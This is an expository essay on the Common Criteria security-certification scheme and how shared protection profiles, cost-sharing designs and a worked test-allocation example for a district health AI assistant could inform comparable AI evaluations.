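The Common Criteria, the international scheme for computer security, makes evaluations comparable by type of product instead of by place. A *protection profile* describes the threats that products of one type, such as firewalls, are likely to face, and the security requirements that follow from them. A laboratory evaluates a product, a national body certifies it, and other countries in the scheme recognise the certificate.

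Common Criteria has seven assurance levels. The Indian Common Criteria Certification Scheme explains that a higher level doesn't necessarily mean better security, only that evaluators have checked the claims more thoroughly. atsec (2012), an evaluation laboratory, reported that countries then recognised each other's certificates up to level 4. But according to slides from CARDIS (2012), a smart card conference, level 4 might not mean quite the same for a smart card as for a larger product. Manufacturers could also write their own statements of what evaluators should check, so two similar products at the same level might have met different requirements.

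In September 2012, the scheme's managers proposed *collaborative protection profiles*, which governments, manufacturers and laboratories would write together. The CCRA Management Committee's *CCRA Vision Statement* (2012) records that every member country agreed these would help make results comparable and repeatable. Where no such profile applied, the committee wanted to limit recognition to level 2. Two countries objected, but a revised agreement adopted the limit in 2014.

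The full text, which a Japanese government agency translated as *CC及びCCRAの適用についての今後の方向性に関するビジョンステートメント* (2012), gives several reasons for the change. The committee wanted to raise the security of ordinary commercial products without greatly increasing their price or delaying their release. It also expected shared profiles to spread the cost of writing requirements, make laboratories more consistent and lower prices by increasing competition.

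Collaborative profiles leave limited room for local needs. A profile may contain only requirements that every national scheme can apply, although it should let countries specify their own approved cryptography. A certificate based on the profile can't cover extra security functions, so a country with an unusual threat has to arrange a separate evaluation. Countries that recognize a certificate accept that the evaluation followed the common rules, but they may still decide that the product is unsuitable for a particular use or apply further legal requirements.

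Common Criteria's *News and Events* lists 36 participating countries as of August 2025. Eighteen countries were issuing certificates in 2023, while others, such as Ethiopia, only accept them. Accepting certificates helps countries without laboratories, but it doesn't ensure that the protection profiles include their threats. Issuing certificates also takes resources. The UK stopped issuing them in 2019 because it thought product evaluation was becoming less relevant to security and saw little demand for it, though it still accepts certificates from other countries. The European Union (2025), by contrast, has built its own scheme on the Common Criteria to certify both products and protection profiles.

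An AI profile could cover medical assistants that health workers with brief training use over weak connections. Rural districts in India and Kenya might share more of its threats with each other than with a bank in their own capital. A certificate based on this profile would show that the assistant had met stated requirements, whereas a TIBER-EU certificate shows only that a bank's test followed the procedure. Common Criteria certificates stay on the main list for five years, but an AI certificate would need to expire much sooner because developers update their models so often.

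### Who pays and what they can compare

The designs divide the costs differently and preserve different comparisons. The entries for AI testing are partly proposals, since few of these arrangements exist yet:

| Design | Who pays | Who maintains it | What people can compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common core | A ministry or group of donors for the core; each place for its own tests | A central body | Models, places and years, but only on the core threats and while the core stays the same |
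| Anchor items | Each place for running them; a central body for checking them | Statisticians at the central body | Places and years, if the anchors work alike in each |
| Shared method | Each place, with help from partners | A coordinator such as MLCommons | Models within one place, and years if that place keeps its tests |
| Results by threat | Each place, at little extra cost | Each place | Models, with any reader's weights; places and years only where the tests match |
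| Protection profiles | Developers for evaluations; governments, developers and laboratories for the profiles | A joint technical group | Models that have met the same profile, but only as pass or fail |

Optional modules may also be unfair to poor districts. Countries that choose a PISA option share its cost, so the fee falls as more of them join. The OECD's *PISA 2029 International Options* sets a base fee of €50,000 for the financial literacy test, and OECD and associate members also pay towards its development. If AI test modules worked this way, a module for a threat found in only a few poor districts would cost each district the most. A ministry or donor would probably have to subsidise it.

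Sharing costs this way also can't fund a core by itself. Each place benefits from a well-maintained core whether or not it contributes, so each has a reason to let others pay. The DHS platform's troubles suggest that a core needs several funders and a budget separate from that of the local tests.

### A design for the health office

Suppose the health ministry sets up a common core for its 20 districts, and the office with the AI assistant for community health workers can afford 500 test attempts a year. It could divide them like this:

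| Part | Attempts | What the tests cover | Who writes them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common core | 200 | Plain questions about doses and danger signs; leaks of patients' records | The ministry, with staff from several districts |
| Local tests | 250 | 150 questions about doses in two mixed languages; 100 calls from villages with a weak signal | The health office, from its threat profile |
| Reserve | 50 | Threats missing from the profile | Testers from outside the office |

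The developer would still run the tests for help with weapons. The core tests would cover threats that probably exist in every district, and the office could run them on several assistants before buying one.

Spending 200 attempts on the core leaves fewer for local tests, which makes rare local failures harder to detect. The office's profile suggests that the assistant misreads about 2 percent of mixed-language questions about doses, and 150 attempts give a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one such failure. If the office spent the core's 200 attempts on these questions as well, it would have the same chance even if the failure rate were only 0.9 percent. This tradeoff seems reasonable because the core also tests threats that matter to the district, but it would not be if most of the core concerned something the assistant never does.

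The ministry could keep half of the core unchanged each year to follow trends and replace the rest to cover new threats. With 100 repeated tests, one office could detect only large improvements, such as a fall in the failure rate from 15 to 4 percent. When several districts report the same local threat, the ministry could move a test for it into the core.

Nurses in neighbouring districts that share a language could also independently mark the same 50 replies each year. If one district's nurses reject 12 of the 50 and the other's reject 6, the ministry would know that some of the difference between the districts' core scores comes from marking. It could then train the nurses together instead of adjusting the scores with a formula.

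Each office would publish the number of attempts and failures and the weight for every threat, along with the date and the model version. The ministry could then compare districts on the core tests and see what else each district considers important.

The ministry still couldn't use failure rates to compare dropped calls in one district with bad advice about snakebite in another. It would do better to compare the offices' estimates of yearly harm when deciding where to send its inspectors first. These estimates would be rough, and the ministry would have to set one scale of severity for all 20 districts.
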